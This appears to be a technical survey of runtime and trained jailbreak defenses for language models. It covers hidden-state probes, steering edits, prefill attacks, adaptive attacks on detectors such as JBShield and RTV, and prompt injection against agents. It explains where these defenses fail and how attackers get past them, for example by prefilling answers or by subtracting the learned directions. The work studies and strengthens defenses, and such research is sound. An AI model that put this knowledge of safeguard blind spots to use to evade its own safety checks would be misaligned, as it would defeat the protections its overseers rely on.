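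In a longer conversation, edited tokens from one turn become part of the next prompt, so the server must either keep their stored values or recompute them. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) instead proposes changing the stored keys and values at one position after the model has read the prompt. This avoids editing each new token, but the server must still prevent other requests from using the changed entries.

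### Reading hidden states in production

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed accounts of detecting misuse in production with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's hidden states without changing them. A linear probe that reads all 32 layers of the example model needs about 262,000 operations per token, twice as many as adding a vector at every layer. Both numbers are tiny, so the difference in computation is little reason to prefer one method over the other.

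*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier system, which used separate language models to check prompts and answers, increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first check with a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states during the conversation. If the probe's score is high, a second classifier, built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores.

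In a month-long shadow deployment, which runs a system on real traffic without affecting users, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. Fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe flagged would therefore have led to a refusal. If the probe had triggered a strong refusal vector directly, as CAST's gate does, the model might have refused up to 5.5% of traffic.

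The new system needed 3.5% of the computation of Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. If that generation added about as much computation as the 2025 version, the overhead is now below 1%. Probes that read every layer detected more jailbreaks than probes that read fewer. CAST's gate reads only one layer, and reading the others would add almost no computation.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes did about as well as a Gemini model prompted to classify the same requests, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was uncertain gave lower error than using Flash every time, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The findings informed probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

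Preparing the probes was harder than running them. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and training on long prompts took over ten times as much computation for similar results. Kramár and colleagues instead designed probes that respond to the strongest signal in a prompt, so that thousands of harmless tokens don't average out a short harmful passage. CAST's condition vector comes from averages over short prompts, so an operator who expects long documents would need to test CAST's gate on them before relying on it.

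## How the defenses hold up against new and adaptive attacks

Many of the success rates in earlier sections come from replayed attacks, in which researchers take prompts that worked before, often on an undefended model, and send them unchanged to the defended one. Shen and colleagues did this in Jailbreak Antidote's main test so they could cover many combinations of attack, defense and model. CC-Delta's held-out attacks are also fixed prompts.

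A replayed prompt gets one try, and nobody has adjusted it to the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for prompts against the defended model and keeps trying after a failure. If a defense stops 95% of attempts, a replay would show an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%, but an attacker who made 20 independent attempts per request would succeed on 64% of requests (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. Some requests are harder to get answered than others, which lowers the 64% figure, but attackers also learn from their failures, which can raise it.

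*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) found a similar gap between replayed and adaptive attacks in a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent retrieves. None of 2,052 replayed attacks succeeded, but an adaptive attacker succeeded 17.5% of the time on one model and 18.8% on another, down from 67% and 73% without the defense. The replay used different tasks and a stricter definition of success, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

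### Jailbreak Antidote's adaptive test

Shen and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN generated new prompts against the defense. They held the safety direction, the sparse mask and the steering strength fixed. The table gives the DSR without and with the edit.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46% → 83% | 78% → 91% | 67% → 86% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70% → 86% | 85% → 93% | 76% → 87% |
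| Llama 3 8B | 73% → 93% | 89% → 95% | 78% → 91% |

The edit helped in all nine cases, but GCG still succeeded on about one request in six on Llama 2 7B.

Llama 3 8B was used in both tests. With the edit, it let through 0.6% of the replayed attacks and 5% to 9% of the adaptive ones. Without the edit, it let through more of the replayed attacks (31.1% on average) than of the adaptive ones (11% to 27%), presumably because the replayed prompts had been selected for their success. This suggests that the replay overstated the protection, though the comparison is rough because the replay covered ten attacks and the adaptive test three.

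The adaptive test is still fairly mild because it uses general-purpose attacks. Shen and colleagues describe no attack whose objective targets the edit itself, and they call defending against attackers who exploit the edit an open challenge. All three models tested are Llamas that already stopped many of the attacks. The test leaves out Gemma 2 9B, where about a fifth of the replayed attacks got through.

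### When the attacker writes the start of the answer

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer so that it seems to have already agreed to a harmful request, and the model continues from there. Anyone who runs a model locally can do this, and some online services allow it too. Standard safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens, where a refusal would normally begin, and the attack replaces those tokens.

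In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied why prefill attacks work, mostly in models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a short prefill reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The prefill didn't change the prompt's hidden states, because tokens can't attend to later ones. A classifier reading those states still classified the requests as harmful.

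Kwon then added a harmfulness direction at different positions. Adding it over the first half of a window, which covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens, brought refusals back to 42%, and adding it over the whole window gave 41%. Adding it over the second half gave only 6%, even at double strength. Adding it to the prompt had no effect. Random directions of the same length also restored some refusals (14% on average in a related run, against 48% for the harmfulness direction), so part of the effect comes from disrupting the text.

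These results suggest that a defense can fail in two ways. If it edits only the prompt, the edit may have too little influence on the answer. If it reads the last token before the model starts writing, it reads the attacker's text, which may resemble the start of an ordinary helpful answer.

A gate that reads the user's prompt before the prefill avoids the second problem. Kwon's classifier works this way and flagged every harmful request in the test, but also 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Its average confidence score dropped from 0.97 to 0.49 when harmful requests were worded differently from its training examples.

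*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) argues more generally that if a defense decides whether to act by comparing hidden states at one layer with a harmless reference, it will miss any attack whose states fall inside that reference. AlphaSteer's protected space is one such reference. The argument is nearly true by definition, so its practical importance depends on whether prefills actually put the hidden states inside the reference.

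Mitra tried to answer this by comparing five settings, including no defense, CAST and AlphaSteer, on seven models, and reported that AlphaSteer often failed against prefills but stopped most other attacks. As a remedy, Mitra proposed a response-time probe that reads the hidden states of the first few generated tokens and halts the answer if they look harmful. In November 2026, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave all of the paper's empirical results unsupported. The probe is still a reasonable idea, but the paper no longer provides evidence that it works.

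Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) provide better evidence in *J-Anchor*, where they tested several defenses with a short prefill and a 500-token one. The table gives the ASR on 313 harmful requests, first for the short prefill and then for the long one. ADA-RK and ADA-LP are two versions of Any-Depth Alignment, a defense designed for long prefills. It repeats the markers that open the assistant's turn so that the model reassesses the request.

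| Defense | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% / 90.4% | 82.7% / 92.3% | 77.3% / 91.7% |
| Refusal vector | 42.8% / 87.5% | 85.6% / 93.9% | 82.8% / 91.1% |
| CAST | 53.4% / 86.9% | 59.1% / 77.6% | 74.1% / 89.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 20.5% / 89.8% | 83.1% / 93.6% | 56.9% / 85.6% |
| ADA-RK | 1.0% / 6.4% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| ADA-LP | 0.3% / 0.3% | 4.8% / 8.9% | 0.0% / 1.3% |
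| J-Anchor | 1.0% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.0% |

AlphaSteer stopped many short prefills on Llama but almost no long ones on any model. A stronger edit might not help, because on Gemma the refusal vector already made the model refuse 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, yet 85.6% of the short prefills still succeeded.

### Correcting the answer as it grows

J-Anchor, Yang and colleagues' own defense, keeps editing while the model reads the prefill and writes the rest. It measures refusal and harmfulness along directions tied to output words such as "sorry" and "illegal". It expresses each score in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. At a marker that comes before the prefill, it sets a target for each refusal direction:

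target = ρ × max(refusal score, harmfulness score)

At later tokens, the size of the edit depends on the gap:

gap = max(target − current refusal score, 0)

Suppose ρ = 3, the refusal score at the marker is 1 and the harmfulness score is 2. The target is then 6. If the prefill lowers the refusal score to 0.5, the edit adds the missing 5.5. Once the model is writing its own tokens, the edit acts only when the refusal score falls below its starting value of 1. A gate prevents the edit if both scores are low at the start.

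On the three models in the table, J-Anchor held the ASR to 1% or less, but on a fourth, Qwen3 8B, 11.5% of long prefills succeeded. With long prefills on Qwen3.5 4B, the ASR was 18.2% when J-Anchor edited only the prefill, 4.8% when it edited only the model's own tokens and 0% when it edited both.

J-Anchor also raised refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts by at most 4 percentage points. ADA-RK stopped nearly as many attacks but made the models refuse 38% to 48% of those prompts. The gate seems essential for mathematics, since removing it lowered Qwen3.5's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 87% to 43%.

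In these experiments, the attacker does not adapt the prefill to J-Anchor. The defense also depends on the model detecting a harmful request before the prefill begins, so combining a prefill with a disguised request would be a harder test.

### JBShield rebuilt as a detector

An adaptive attack by Derya and Sunar on Llama 3 8B had an attack success rate of 53.4% against JBShield's detector and 30.7% against its edits in the main test. Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), detects jailbreaks but does not edit hidden states.

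JBShield reads one token at one layer for each concept. RTV reads the last five tokens of the prompt at layers 18, 25 and 32 and computes the cosine similarity between each hidden state and that layer's refusal direction. The result is a fingerprint of 15 numbers. RTV then measures how far the fingerprint f lies from the average harmless fingerprint and from the average harmful one:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

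μ is the average for one of the groups, and Σ describes how much the group's 15 numbers vary and how they vary together. The formula gives the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single number is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Suppose harmless prompts average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and harmful ones average −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A prompt that scores 0 is 4 standard deviations from the harmless average and 3 from the harmful one.

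RTV flags a prompt if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, which means the prompt resembles neither group. Prompts from the attack on JBShield tend to fall between the two groups. Like JBShield, RTV relies on the model's own training to handle plain harmful requests.

With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, RTV caught all 164 prompts from that attack. But if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, RTV would flag about 50 harmless prompts for each attack it caught. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 81% of the attack prompts, and that ratio would fall to about 12 to one.

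Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack reached an ASR of 7% and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Most of the failed searches reached the limit of 600 steps, so allowing more steps might raise the ASR, but probably only a little, because the successful searches usually finished early.

RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks, and it caught every prompt from five of nine standard attacks. It did worse than JBShield on attacks written in fluent language, catching 58% of PAIR prompts compared with JBShield's 77%, and 72% of AutoDAN prompts compared with JBShield's 97%. All these results come from Llama 3 8B.

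### Defenses trained into the model

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, use hidden states to train a model instead of editing them at runtime. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) takes a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. The two prompts end with the same few template markers, and ACT trains the model to have the same hidden states there for both. For each marker and layer, the loss is

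loss = ‖h(jailbreak, trained model) − h(plain request, original model)‖²

If training succeeds, the model treats the jailbreak like the plain request, which it would normally refuse. Shah and colleagues needed only about 100 such pairs per model, plus 100 ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

ACT was tested on five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The adaptive test used another language model trained to attack each defended model. This attacker succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the undefended models, but ACT reduced its success rate to near zero on three of the five.

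Testing defenses only on a fixed set of attacks can lead a developer to choose the method that does worse against an adaptive attacker. An example is the comparison between ACT and output training, which trains on the model's written output. On a standard set of prompt injections for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the attack success rate was 4.4% for output training and 29.6% for ACT. Against an adaptive attacker on another benchmark, it was 57.4% for output training and 37.0% for ACT.

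ACT is also closely related to steering. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the hidden states of the trained and original versions of Qwen3 8B, which gave one direction per layer. Adding these directions to the original model at the highest strength made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, but also about 21% of harmless prompts. Subtracting them from the trained model made it answer most jailbreaks. A runtime edit therefore seems able to approximate some of what training does. Shah and colleagues did not test the steered model against an adaptive attacker, so it is unclear how much of ACT's robustness the directions provide.

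The CounterSteer paper compares runtime and trained defenses more directly, though only for prompt injection. CounterSteer subtracts a direction from every token of retrieved text while the model reads it. This greatly reduced attacks that make an agent call the wrong tool, but was less effective when the agent called the right tool with the attacker's content in it, such as a different email address. Among the defenses Russinovich tested, only SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model, stopped this second kind of attack.

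The likely reason is that the model makes the decision after CounterSteer has finished editing. Russinovich could read the decision from the hidden states only as the model wrote the tool call. But steering during writing didn't solve the problem either, so editing later, which helps against prefills, is not a general remedy.

### Reasoning models

There is little evidence on how runtime jailbreak defenses work in reasoning models. Shah and colleagues note that earlier methods such as AdaSteer have rarely been tested on reasoning models, and Yang and colleagues turned reasoning off in both of their Qwen models. The steering experiment on Qwen3 8B shows that an edit can cause refusals in a reasoning model, but it did not test a complete defense.

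A long chain of thought gives the model more opportunities to reason its way to complying after an edit to the prompt. To test this for trained defenses, Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's reasoning with pro-compliance reasoning from the undefended model. ACT models continued to refuse, while models trained on written output often complied. A similar test of CAST or AlphaSteer would be useful.

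Both models in CounterSteer's adaptive test reason before acting, so activation edits can reduce at least some attacks on such models. The edits hurt performance more on some tasks where the model had to reason about the edited text. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* reports that a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an ordinary chat model did not transfer cleanly to a related reasoning model. The experiment did not involve safety, but it suggests that operators should compute and test a new direction for a reasoning model even when that model is built from a familiar one.

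### Who controls the model

A runtime edit protects a model only while the operator controls both the weights and the serving code. Mitra acknowledges that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the edit. Shen and colleagues warn that someone who gains control of the steering strength could make it negative, which would leave the model less safe than with no edit.

A trained defense is copied along with the model's weights, but fine-tuning can still remove refusals. Subtracting ACT's directions undid most of its protection without any training.

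When an operator serves the model online, users can't remove the edit. The operator can also refuse prefills, which blocks prefill attacks without changing the hidden states.
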